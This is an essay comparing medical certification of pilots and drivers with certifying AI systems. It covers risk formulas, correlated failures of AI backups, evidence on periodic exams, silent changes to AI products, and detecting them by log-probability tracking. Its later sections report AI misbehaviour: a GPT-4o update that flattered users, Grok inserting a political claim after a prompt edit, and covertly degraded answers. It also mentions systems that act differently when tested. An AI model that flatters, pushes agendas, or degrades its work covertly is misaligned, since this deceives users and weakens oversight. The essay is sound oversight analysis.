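- V reflects the type of vehicle, with 1 for a heavy truck and 0.28 for a car. Canada's commercial drivers were involved in about 2% of all road accidents but 7.2% of fatal ones, and 2 ÷ 7.2 is 0.28.
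- SCI is the yearly chance of sudden cardiac incapacitation.
- Ac is the chance that such an event kills or injures someone else. It is 0.02, because fewer than 2% of reported cases in Canada did so.

Canadian guidelines already let truck drivers return to work three months after a heart attack if they passed an exercise test and met certain other conditions. The specialists estimated such a driver's yearly risk of incapacitation at 1%, which gives

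RH = 0.25 × 1 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.00005

or 1 in 20,000 a year. For a private driver to pose the same risk to others,

0.00005 = 0.04 × 0.28 × SCI × 0.02

which makes SCI 0.223. A private driver with a 22% chance of collapsing within the year is thus no more dangerous to others than the truck driver with a 1% chance.

The Canadian Cardiovascular Society's 2023 guideline keeps both thresholds but acknowledges that the benchmark is arbitrary and that no licensing authority has written an acceptable risk into law. The benchmark is also far looser than aviation's. A pilot at the 1% limit who flies 800 hours a year has less than a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing a fatal accident through illness, about a sixtieth of the truck driver's figure. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the Canadian one includes injuries and an airliner crash can kill hundreds.

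### The same heart, different jobs

Both calculations make fitness depend on the task as well as the person. Someone with a 3% yearly risk of collapse is unfit to drive a heavy truck but fit to drive a car. They could also drive a taxi, for which the limit is about 3.6%. A taxi driver spends as much time on the road as a trucker, but the limit is higher because a taxi is less destructive than a truck.

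Aviation makes similar distinctions within one aircraft. In Gray and colleagues' examples, a pilot's yearly risk of sudden incapacitation from a heart attack should be below 0.5%, or up to 1% if another qualified pilot must be on board. For cabin crew, 2% may be acceptable. The kind of failure matters too. They describe a 43-year-old airline pilot with an occasional irregular heartbeat that has a 2% to 5% chance of returning each year. A strict 1% rule would ground him, but the episodes cause only mild palpitations, so he could keep his certificate.

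An AI certificate would therefore have to specify the job. A hospital model could be fit to draft discharge letters but unfit to suggest doses, even if it made mistakes equally often at both. Working hours matter too. If software drove a taxi for half of every day, twice the commercial driver's share, the Canadian formula would allow it only half the taxi driver's yearly failure rate, assuming its failures were as likely to hurt someone.

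### When the backup has the same fault

The 1% rule can tolerate a fairly high failure rate because two pilots rarely fail for the same reason at the same time. Airlines have to keep the two pilots' risks independent. In the surveys that ICAO's manual cites, stomach and bowel trouble made up 75% of in-flight incapacitations, and the manual recommends separate meals for the two pilots. Because both pilots breathe the same air, they can still both be affected by lack of oxygen or toxic fumes, which *Report on pilot incapacitation management* (Roelen, Simons and colleagues, 2024) lists among the external causes of incapacitation.

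Running a second copy of an AI system on another computer helps if the first computer breaks, but not if the model misreads a situation. The copy has the same weights and will probably misread it too, much as two pilots who eat the same meal can both fall ill from it. A defect present in every copy is called a shared fault.

The effect on the 1% rule is easy to illustrate, though the figures are hypothetical because nobody has measured them for an AI pilot. Let *s* be the share of failures that affect both copies, and suppose that the backup handles the others as well as a human colleague would. The chance that takeover fails is then

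*s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.01

If *s* is zero, this is the traditional 0.01. If one failure in 100 is shared, it roughly doubles, and if one in ten is shared, it rises elevenfold. If every failure is shared, it reaches 1, and the rule's result worsens a hundredfold:

1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1 = 1/10,000,000

Operator failures alone would then account for all the fatal accidents allowed from every cause, including weather and engine failure. To bring the risk back to one in a billion, the yearly failure limit would have to fall from 1% to 0.01%.

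Even the hundredfold figure may be too low, because it still assumes that a failure during most of the flight is harmless. If neither copy can recover, a failure in mid-flight is as dangerous as one on landing, and a second pilot's full thousandfold benefit is lost.

Software failures may also be harder to notice. ICAO's manual tells pilots to suspect incapacitation when a colleague twice fails to respond appropriately. An AI system that has misjudged a situation usually keeps responding promptly and fluently, and a backup with the same fault would classify its answers as appropriate.

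### One fault in a whole fleet

The Canadian formula assesses one driver at a time, so adding up its results doesn't show whether drivers will fail together. Among 4,000 truck drivers with a 1% yearly risk, about 40 will become incapacitated in a typical year, on different days and different roads. If 4,000 vehicles run the same software, and there is a 1% chance each year that a faulty update disables them all, the average is also 40 vehicles a year. But on average, 99 years in every 100 would have no failures and one would have all 4,000 vehicles fail at once, unless the supplier released updates in stages and caught the fault early.

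ABC7's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reports a milder real case. In June 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled almost 4,000 vehicles because their software could fail to recognise construction zones and ramp closures on freeways. Some had driven into closed zones in San Francisco and Phoenix. The US road safety regulator said every recalled vehicle had the fault, including those that had never encountered a closed ramp.

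One advantage of shared software is that a correction can also reach every vehicle, whereas a doctor would have to treat 4,000 truck drivers individually.

### Would a different backup help?

The obvious remedy is a backup from another supplier, but separately written programs can still fail together. Since the 1970s, engineers have had separate teams write the same piece of ordinary software and let the versions vote. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 programmers at two universities worked from one specification without talking to each other, and their programs failed together far more often than they would have by chance.

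Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They had agents based on 23 models write the program in three programming languages and ran the 48 versions that passed a first screening on a million test inputs. At least two versions failed on the same input 429 times, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Most of the failures came from one geometrical mistake, which agents from several suppliers made in all three languages.

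Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single versions to 131 for groups of three that decided by majority. If the versions had failed independently, the groups would have averaged less than one failure. Voting corrected mistakes that only one version made, including those of the worst program, which failed 10,469 times on its own. It could not correct a mistake that two of the three versions shared, and thousands of the 17,296 possible groups still failed about 419 times each.

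*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and twelve models. Voting among three versions achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and only 27% when all three versions came from the same model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. Failures also overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest allowed values, so a backup may be least independent in the unusual situations where it is most needed.

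AI models' errors are also correlated outside programming. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, models from three competing companies, on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly aligned. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough numerical estimates. On two of its question sets, averaging 15 models reduced their shared error by at most 4%, whereas independent errors would have shrunk by almost three quarters. Models from the same family did not make noticeably more similar errors than models from different families.

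Having different suppliers is therefore poor evidence that two models fail independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two models, from Google and the company Writer, with no publicly known connection. When both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. It is unclear whether better models will solve this problem. That paper found more overlap in errors among accurate models, while Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures.

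Ron and colleagues were able to compare failures for 158 pairs of programs from different agents. In 87 pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs, but in 50 their failures showed no positive correlation. A backup from a different agent can therefore restore much of the lost protection, if someone has tested that particular pair on difficult cases. An examiner who assumed the traditional 0.01 could be wrong by a factor of up to 100.

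### Would a human backup help?

A person is less likely to share a model's blind spots. But the second pilot in the 1% rule sits at the controls, has trained for the emergency and looks after one aircraft. A remote helper may look after many vehicles, which may all need help at once.

On 20 December 2025, a power failure put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and they sent so many requests that a backlog formed. Cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. There were too few helpers for a problem that affected the whole fleet, though their judgement was not at fault.

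Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 1,000 cars needs a minute of human help once every ten hours. Two helpers can just about cope. If a blackout makes every car need help once every ten minutes, the fleet needs 100 helpers. The chance that a human fails to take over therefore depends on how many other cars are in trouble, which the 1% rule leaves out. After the San Francisco blackout, Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that such fleets can handle an earthquake.

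Aircraft manufacturers want to let one pilot fly the cruise phase of long flights while the other sleeps. Simons, Maher and colleagues (2025) object in *Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations* that the pilot at the controls might lose consciousness without waking the other, and that no available monitoring system detects incapacitation reliably enough to raise the alarm. They conclude that the 1% rule cannot cover such flights, even though both pilots would still be on board, and that aviation needs a new way to assess the risk.

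## What periodic examination catches and what it misses

Doctors have examined pilots and drivers for decades, but few studies can estimate how many accidents this prevents. There is fair evidence that examiners recognise riskier people, but much weaker evidence that examining everyone at intervals makes roads or skies safer. Some studies of older drivers suggest the opposite.

### Recognising risk and reducing it

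The largest data set covers American truck and bus drivers. FMCSA's *Effect of the Length of Medical Certification on Safety* (2023) matched their medical certificates with crash records from 2014 to 2020. An examiner with doubts about a driver can issue a certificate for less than the full 24 months, and drivers with shorter certificates generally had a higher crash risk. At ages 51 to 55, those with certificates of three months or less had 1.36 times the risk of those with 24 months, and those with between six and 12 months had 1.07 times the risk. The youngest drivers, aged 21 to 25, were a partial exception, as those with certificates of six to 12 months had 0.91 times the risk of drivers their age with 24 months.

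The data can't show that the examination process "is working", although Hallquist (2023) concludes that it is in *Effect of Length of Medical Certification on Safety*, a set of slides on the same study. A ratio of 1.36 would fit equally well if examination and treatment had halved these drivers' risk or if the examiners had noticed who was ill and changed nothing. Telling the two apart would require comparing these drivers with similar drivers whom nobody had examined. The study also leaves out everyone who failed, so it can't count the crashes that examiners prevented by keeping those people off the road. Nor do the records show a driver's diagnosis, treatment or mileage, or who was at fault. Hallquist also says in the slides that it is premature to report that drivers with short certificates are more likely to crash.

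A randomised trial could settle the matter, but the Canadian Cardiovascular Society acknowledges that no study has randomly assigned heart patients to drive or stop driving, or even to receive or not receive a doctor's advice to stop. The society adds that its evidence doesn't show the effect of suspending these patients' licences or making doctors report them.

Recognising risk in a particular person is also hard. *Off the Mark* (Werfelman, 2012) describes 15 pilots at one airline who had a heart attack, a stroke or a similar event over 16 years. Routine screening with a standard risk calculator had picked up six of them and missed the other nine, though 15 cases are too few to give a reliable detection rate. Age, which needs no examination, is a strong predictor by itself. Among British commercial pilots in 2004, the yearly rate of incapacitation rose from 0.11% for those in their twenties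 to 1.20% for those in their sixties, which is above the 1% rule's limit.

### Testing older drivers

Some countries and states test older drivers before renewing their licences and others don't, so researchers can compare them. Siren and Haustein (2015), in *Driving licences and medical screening in old age*, reviewed about 20 years of such comparisons and found no evidence that general screening by age improves safety.

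Finland required a medical check from age 70 and Sweden had no age-related screening, yet Finnish drivers were no safer. Finland also had a higher death rate among pedestrians aged 70 and over. In Australia, drivers in Sydney had to pass a medical assessment and a driving test at 80, while those in Melbourne faced neither. The Sydney drivers crashed more, both per licence and per hour of driving. Denmark added a cognitive test to its existing procedure in 2006. Researchers found no safety benefit, but more people died while walking or cycling. (Siren co-wrote the Danish study.)

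Each comparison has an obvious weakness. Sydney and Melbourne have different roads and traffic, and a before-and-after study can reflect anything else that changed in Denmark around 2006. But the results agree well enough to need an explanation.

Perhaps the tests discourage the wrong people. In another Australian study that Siren and Haustein describe, older people in places with compulsory medical tests were 1.5 to 2.2 times as likely to say they didn't drive. Yet the share of drivers with poor sight or cognition was about the same with and without testing. Presumably, many safe drivers gave up because the test worried them.

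The tests may also be too crude to predict such a rare event. As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 of 10,000 drivers will have a serious crash next year. A test that fails 70% of those 100 and only 10% of the rest would take 70 dangerous drivers off the road, along with 990 safe ones.

The standard medical may not test the right things. *Older automobile drivers*, a dissertation from the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm, compared drivers who had been convicted over crashes with those who had not. A medical examination found no difference between the groups, but tests of memory and spatial ability did.

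People who stop driving still have to travel, and walking and cycling are more dangerous for them than driving. In 2009, Japan introduced a cognitive test for drivers aged 75 and over. Injuries among women of that age while walking or cycling then rose, according to AOP's *Biking and walking accidents increase after introduction of cognitive testing* (2020). Since 2017, drivers whose results suggest dementia have had to see a doctor, and they lose their licence if the diagnosis is confirmed, according to *News Coverage of Older Drivers’ Fatal Car Crashes*.

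A later study estimated the effect of the 2017 rule on people aged 70 and over. In the 34 months after it took effect, there were 3,670 fewer collisions than expected among drivers but 959 more injuries among pedestrians and cyclists, Medical Xpress (2023) reports. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a collision may hurt nobody. Crashes fell only among men, according to The Hospitalist. The authorities were also urging older people to hand in their licences voluntarily, so the rule may not account for all of either change. The University of Tsukuba, where one of the researchers works, advises using such tests to remove only the drivers most likely to crash soon.

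Some evidence supports periodic examination. After Florida introduced an eye test for drivers aged 80 and over in 2004, their death rate fell while the state's overall rate rose. Among New Zealand drivers who eventually passed a compulsory driving test, each earlier failed attempt predicted a 33% higher crash risk, so the test measured something related to crash risk.

*Driver license renewal policies and fatal crash involvement rates of older drivers*, which covers the United States from 1986 to 2011, found fewer fatal crashes among drivers aged 85 and over where they had to renew in person. An eye test gave a similar benefit where drivers could otherwise renew remotely, but added nothing where they already had to renew in person. The study found no benefit from road tests, though it had too little data to rule one out. It is unclear why renewing in person matters so much. Staff may notice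 when someone is confused, or people who know they are unfit may stay at home.

### Pilots who left the FAA's medical system

BasicMed, which began in May 2017, lets American private pilots bypass the FAA's examiners, giving researchers a comparison within one country. Congress has since widened the scheme, and the FAA's *Regulatory Updates to BasicMed* (2024) raised the maximum aircraft weight from 6,000 to 12,500 pounds.

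*Estimated Accident Risk for BasicMed vs. Medically Certified U.S. Pilots* (Mills and Greenhaw, 2021) compared 28,904 BasicMed pilots with 95,305 holders of third-class certificates through 2019. The two groups had almost the same accident rate. After adjustment for age, flying hours and other differences, the odds of an accident were 1.09 times as high under BasicMed. The 95% confidence interval was 0.91 to 1.30, so the data are consistent with anything from 9% lower odds to 30% higher odds.

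The study's main weakness is that these pilots had only recently left the old system. Among those who had an accident, the median time since their last FAA examination was 2.9 years, so the study cannot show the effect of ten years without one.

A second FAA study, *Assessing Mortality Between the BasicMed Population and Third-Class Medically Certificated Pilots* (Norris, Skaggs and Chidester, 2022), looked at deaths wherever they occurred. It found that BasicMed pilots had three times the risk of dying from a stroke or heart attack compared with third-class certificate holders, after adjustment for age and past special issuances. This estimate is based on 39 deaths against five, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.2 to 7.8. Norris and colleagues suspect most of the difference comes from illnesses the pilots already had. A pilot who expected to fail the FAA's examination had a good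 reason to choose BasicMed.

That finding suggests that the FAA's examiners had been keeping some sick pilots on the ground, but it doesn't show that more aircraft crashed. The BasicMed pilots' death rate from these causes was about 0.06% a year, far below the 1% limit for airline pilots, although that figure excludes nonfatal strokes and heart attacks.

In *Determining if there is a medical vs. human factors/experience risk tradeoff*, Greenhaw and Tvaryanas (2023) counted the accidents and incidents that investigators blamed on a pilot's health. They found two among BasicMed pilots and 15 among pilots with third-class medical certificates, who flew about six times as many hours.

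| Measure | BasicMed | Third-class certificate | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents per 100,000 flight hours | 7.3 | 7.0 | Mills and Greenhaw |
| Fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours | 1.6 | 1.4 | Mills and Greenhaw |
| Deaths from stroke or heart attack per 1,000 pilots a year, unadjusted | 0.59 | 0.08 | Norris and colleagues |
| Medically caused accidents and incidents per million flight hours | 0.29 | 0.37 | Greenhaw and Tvaryanas |

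The last row is shaky because Greenhaw and Tvaryanas had to estimate BasicMed pilots' hours from those of third-class pilots. Comparing illness with human error and similar causes is more informative. Those causes accounted for 212 cases among BasicMed pilots and 2,128 among the others, and illness made up less than 1% of the combined total in both groups. Even a perfect medical examination could have prevented only a few of these accidents, unless investigators often overlook illness.

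Sport pilots, who fly light aircraft without any medical certificate, have more accidents than private pilots. Norris and Skaggs (2023), in *Exploring the Safety of Sport Pilots*, matched 2,585 sport pilots with as many private pilots and found that the sport group had 1.8 times the accident risk after adjusting for age. But investigators listed a medical factor in only seven of the 153 accidents. Much of the gap may be due to inexperience, since a sport licence takes as little as 20 hours of flying, or to the type of aircraft. The number of hours each group flew is also unknown.

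### What pilots don't tell the examiner

An examiner can measure eyesight or blood pressure without relying on the pilot's honesty, but may learn of depression, blackouts or medicines bought elsewhere only if the pilot mentions them. These problems also matter in flight. Werfelman reports that of 16 medical events British pilots had during flights or simulator sessions in 2004, six were psychiatric.

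Many pilots admit that they avoid doctors. *Multinational comparison study of aircraft pilot healthcare avoidance behaviour* (Hoffman, Patel and colleagues, 2023) found that 56% of 3,765 American pilots and 55% of 1,405 Canadian pilots had at some point avoided healthcare for fear of losing their flying status. In a US survey described in Practical Neurology's *Airline Pilots May Hide Medical Problems According to New Research Study*, 26.8% had misrepresented or withheld information and 7% had not disclosed a prescription medicine. *Self-Reported Health Care Avoidance Behavior in U.S. Military Pilots* found that 72% of 264 military pilots had avoided healthcare and a third had flown with a new symptom they thought needed a doctor. These surveys recruited volunteers, mainly online. Pilots with a grievance may have been keener to answer, which would inflate the percentages, but others may have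 been afraid to admit anything, even anonymously.

In *Mental health of airline pilots in France*, Percheron, Prouvost-Keller and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,220 members of the main French pilots' union. Of those who answered the question, 36% said they had hidden psychological symptoms from their examiner for fear of losing their certificate. About 24% of this group scored in the range for a confirmed anxiety disorder, compared with 6% of those who had hidden nothing. The examination was therefore least informative about the pilots who most needed it. On a further question, 78% of those who answered said they would report symptoms if their career were safe.

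The worst known consequence came on 24 March 2015, when the copilot of a Germanwings airliner locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. He had a valid medical certificate, but French investigators found that his symptoms had begun about five months after its last renewal. He consulted several doctors in the following months, but none alerted the aviation authorities, and he didn't tell his airline. A yearly examination could not have caught an illness that started and became severe between two appointments. The stand-down duty covered this situation, but it failed because it relied on the judgement and honesty of a severely ill man.

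In 2018 the European Union responded with rules that require airlines to assess pilots psychologically before they start flying passengers, and to offer a support programme where pilots can get confidential help from trained colleagues. The rules took effect in 2021. When Percheron and colleagues ran their survey in autumn 2022, more than a year later, concealment was still common. There is no earlier French figure to show whether it had declined.

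American reform has been slower. The Mental Health in Aviation Act would give the FAA two years to revise its rules to encourage pilots to disclose mental illness, according to AOPA's *House passes pilot mental health bill*. The House passed it in September 2025. AIN's *Senate Transportation Committee Advances Pilot Mental Health Bill* (2026) reports that a Senate committee approved it unanimously the following April.

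### Honest mistakes on a form

Sport divers in Britain have certified their own health since 2001. St Leger Dowse, Waterman and colleagues surveyed 672 of them for *Does self-certification reflect the cardiac health of UK sport divers?* (2015). Of these, 119 had high blood pressure, and 25 of those 119 had never had a diving medical. Twelve divers reported angina and six reported a heart attack. Australia used to require one examination before a diver's first course and none afterwards. *Experienced, recreational scuba divers in Australia continue to dive despite medical contraindications* (2002) found that 36 of 346 club divers had a history of asthma, and 36 had a history of high blood pressure or heart disease. The survey could not show whether they had hidden these conditions at the examination or developed them later. Neither study measured whether the divers had more accidents.

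Some people give wrong answers on health forms by honest mistake. Cheung and Meintjes (2021), in *The usefulness of the RSTC medical questionnaire in pre-participation health risk assessment*, gave a Chinese version of an older diving health form to 117 clinic patients in Hong Kong and then interviewed them. Of the 33 who answered "no" to every question, only 25 were right on all of them. The question about "any form of lung disease" identified just one of the 19 people who had one, mostly because people with asthma didn't think of it as a lung disease. A separate question that named asthma and wheezing identified nearly all of them. The form also missed a patient on kidney dialysis because no question covered it. The participants were patients and few had ever dived, so real applicants might do better or worse.

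### Who would hide a change in an AI system

An AI system has no salary or pension to protect, but the company that supplies it has revenue to protect. (Whether the system behaves differently when it detects a test is a separate problem.) The company is also the one that knows when an engineer has edited a prompt or loosened a filter. If reporting the change means weeks of re-testing while customers wait, the company has a reason to call it minor or say nothing. Boeing's account of the 737 MAX to the FAA shows how much can depend on how a company describes a change.

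The Hong Kong study suggests that the question should be specific. Asking a supplier about "any material change" leaves as much room for error as asking about lung disease did. "Have you edited the system prompt since 1 March?" is harder to misunderstand, and a supplier who answers it falsely has no excuse. Europe's list of seven events for pilots is specific in the same way.

The French pilots' answers suggest that people disclose more when the consequences are milder. AI companies have an advantage here, because a pilot who reports depression may be grounded for months, whereas a company that reports an update could often keep selling the approved version while an examiner tests the new one. This advantage disappears when the update fixes a dangerous fault in the approved version.

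Regulators would also need to count the harm that occurs while a system is unavailable. If a hospital loses its approved dosing assistant for a month, its doctors may calculate doses carefully by hand, or they may ask an unapproved chatbot on their phones. A regulator who counted only the approved system's errors would miss any resulting harm, much as a count of older drivers' collisions leaves out older people who stop driving and are injured while cycling.

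It should be easier to find out whether re-examination works for AI systems than for people. A regulator could randomly assign minor updates to full re-testing or a brief check, then compare how many errors each group caused in use. Serious accidents are rare, so the trial would need to include a great many updates or count smaller mistakes too.

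## How AI behaviour changes under an unchanged name, and how the change is detected

A silent change is a change in an AI system's behaviour that its name and version label do not show and that nobody tells its users about. Any part of the system's configuration can cause one. Regulators cannot rely on suppliers to report every silent change, because a supplier may keep quiet about some and not know about others that happen by accident. In several of the documented cases, users complained for weeks before the supplier found the cause.

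### New weights

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began replacing the weights of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, without changing its name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had expected the update to be subtle and did not proactively announce it.

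OpenAI's automated tests of the new version looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night the company edited the system prompt as a stopgap, and on Monday it started a rollback (a return to an earlier version), which took about 24 hours. Within a week, users had talked to the old model, the new model, the new model with an edited prompt, and the old model again, all under the name GPT-4o.

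OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may have combined to cause the problem. An examiner who assessed each change separately could have passed them all. The update also followed several others, since OpenAI counted five major ones to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the year after its launch.

Worries about shifting models go back at least to 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared versions of ChatGPT on several tests and found that its behaviour had changed. Their study is now mainly of historical interest. It was never strong evidence of unannounced change because, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), the versions it compared were explicitly different.

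Sometimes a supplier redirects an old model name to a different model. In September 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek announced that requests for its V4 Pro model would go to the smaller and cheaper V4.1 Flash, according to *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026), a post on the anonymous blog The AI Downside. The announcement came only days before the switch. Customers who read the notice would know about the change, but a program written for V4 Pro would keep sending requests under that name and get answers from V4.1 Flash.

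### System prompts and settings

Editing a system prompt doesn't require retraining the model, so one employee can change a chatbot's answers within minutes. The AI company xAI had three such incidents in 2025 with Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that Grok briefly censored some sources in February and that xAI blamed an unauthorised change.

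The second incident began at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, when someone added an instruction for Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. For a few hours Grok brought up "white genocide" in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). Whoever made the edit had bypassed xAI's review process. The company promised stricter reviews and a team to watch for incidents around the clock, and it began publishing its system prompts. But a third faulty prompt reached users in July, which xAI attributed to a bad update, according to Chauvin and colleagues.

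A more instructive case comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. In spring 2026 users complained for weeks that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default setting for how much the model reasons before it answers, because long waits made the program seem frozen. It explained this inside the product, but most users kept the new default. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.
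- On 26 March it shipped software that was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour. A bug made the deletion happen at every later turn of the session, so the assistant seemed forgetful and repeated itself. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more detail, and text between tool calls to 25. Weeks of testing had found no harm. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

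The bug had got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test. Because the three changes affected different users at different times, the complaints looked like random dissatisfaction. At first, Anthropic did not reproduce the problems in its tests or its own use of the product.

Throughout this period, the company's application programming interface (API), which other firms' software uses to send requests to the same models, was unaffected. An examiner who tested the model through the API every week would have found nothing wrong while Claude Code deteriorated, so a certificate for Claude Code would have to be based on tests of Claude Code itself.

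### Filters and routing

Safety filters can change an answer without blocking it. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its filters openly passed certain requests about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Fable 5 still answered requests about building advanced AI models, but with deliberately reduced quality and without notifying the user.

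Anthropic had disclosed the hidden restriction in one paragraph of a 319-page document and estimated that it would affect 0.03% of traffic. After researchers protested, the company apologised and said it would make the restriction visible. The restriction had been there from the first day, so the change was making it visible. Anthropic also said it was still refining the filters, so more changes would follow under the same name.

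Openly passing requests to another model also makes a system harder to examine. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test questions or handed them to Opus 4.8. A test score for Fable 5 could therefore partly reflect Opus 4.8's performance. The effect was smaller in ordinary use, where more than 95% of sessions involved no handover, according to an early Anthropic figure quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*.

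OpenAI rerouted users too, and at first some of them had to discover this themselves. The thread *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026) records a case from 12 February 2026. A programmer who had chosen GPT-5.3-Codex found it slower and oddly different in the afternoon, switched on detailed logging and saw that GPT-5.2 was answering. The likely cause was a filter that flags suspicious cybersecurity activity and sends those requests to the less capable model. *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the company's plan to start notifying rerouted users. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that by the end of April the product displayed a notice and the response logs named the model in use, and that legitimate programming work often triggered the filter. After repeated flags, OpenAI could reroute everything a customer sent.

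### Compression and faulty servers

A supplier can compress a model by storing each weight with fewer digits (quantization). The model then costs less to run but may answer some questions worse. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many suppliers, has an option for compressed models that is on by default, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI模型名實不符引關注 恐衝擊服務合約及法律證據* (商傳媒, 2026). Chauvin and colleagues suspect that some suppliers also compress models without telling anyone, but they cite no confirmed case.

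Faults in serving software and hardware are better documented. In August and September 2025, three of them overlapped at Anthropic, which runs its models on three kinds of chip. The first sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that it affected 16% of that model's requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. The second was a server with the wrong settings, which corrupted the output of three models for several days. The third was in a compiler, the program that translates a model's calculations into instructions for the chip, and affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

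The weights were not at fault in any of these cases. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the routing error from 5 August to 4 September and credits users' detailed reports with helping the company isolate the faults. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes symptoms such as odd characters and broken code, so some errors were easy to see once someone looked.

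Ordinary alarms miss such changes because the system keeps answering promptly and sends no error messages. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) estimates that customers take between 24 hours and several weeks to discover a supplier's silent update, which fits the cases above. It also classes 53% of 36 public failures of AI and other software as silent. The sample includes invented legal citations and the British Post Office's faulty accounting system, so that percentage doesn't measure how often updates go unnoticed.

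### Tracking probabilities

An outside examiner needs a cheap test to run all the time, because waiting for complaints is a poor way to protect hospital patients and repeating a full examination every hour would be expensive. One volunteer project spent $5 a day running a set of standard tests on five models four times a day, and stopped after 40 days.

Chauvin and colleagues found a much cheaper signal. Some suppliers return, along with the answer, the logarithms of the model's highest probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). These log probabilities can shift even when the answer stays the same, much as a blood test result can change before a patient feels ill.

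The method, log-probability tracking, works as follows:

1. Send the model the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities that come back.
2. Repeat this several times in each of two periods. The numbers wobble even if nothing has changed, because the supplier processes each request together with other customers' requests and on different chips. A single pair of readings therefore proves nothing.
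3. For each token, average its log probabilities within each period.
4. Take the difference between the two averages for each token, ignore the sign, and average these differences over all tokens.

In symbols, with *n* tokens and averages *a* in the first period and *b* in the second, the result is

S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

Suppose, with invented numbers, that only two tokens matter. The average for "Hello" falls from −1.20 to −1.35, and the average for "The" rises from −2.00 to −1.95. The differences are 0.15 and 0.05, so S is 0.10.

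Whether a difference of 0.10 is large depends on how much the readings normally vary. A permutation test can check this without assuming a particular distribution for the noise. The examiner pools the readings from both periods, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculates S. The examiner repeats this, say, 1,000 times and counts how many random splits gave a difference at least as large as the real one. If only three did, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the model or something around it has probably changed.

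A model's response to "x" could reveal that someone has retrained it on, say, medical records, because training usually shifts all of a model's weights a little. Training in one subject is also known to affect answers in others.

To measure how well this works, Chauvin and colleagues took five small open models and made 58 altered versions of each, 290 in all, by fine-tuning on one to 512 examples, deleting a share of the weights, or adding random noise. They then compared their method with two other methods, one that asked the model 100 multiple-choice algebra questions and one that compared the wording of longer answers.

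| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparing longer answers | 0.670 | $146 |

The AUC is the chance that a method gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Tracking's lead over the algebra questions could be luck, since the margins of error overlap widely. The difference in cost is too large to be luck, as is the difference in sensitivity to some kinds of change. Tracking reliably detected the loss of one weight in 1,024, while the algebra questions required a loss of one in 16 and the comparison of longer answers required a loss of half.

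All three methods performed poorly on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute and changes the weights far less. For one training example, the shift was about 3,000 times smaller than with ordinary fine-tuning. The test did not include edited system prompts or altered filters, and its largest model had eight billion weights, far fewer than the leading commercial models. The AUC of 0.915 therefore applies to changes in the weights of small models.

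### What hourly monitoring found

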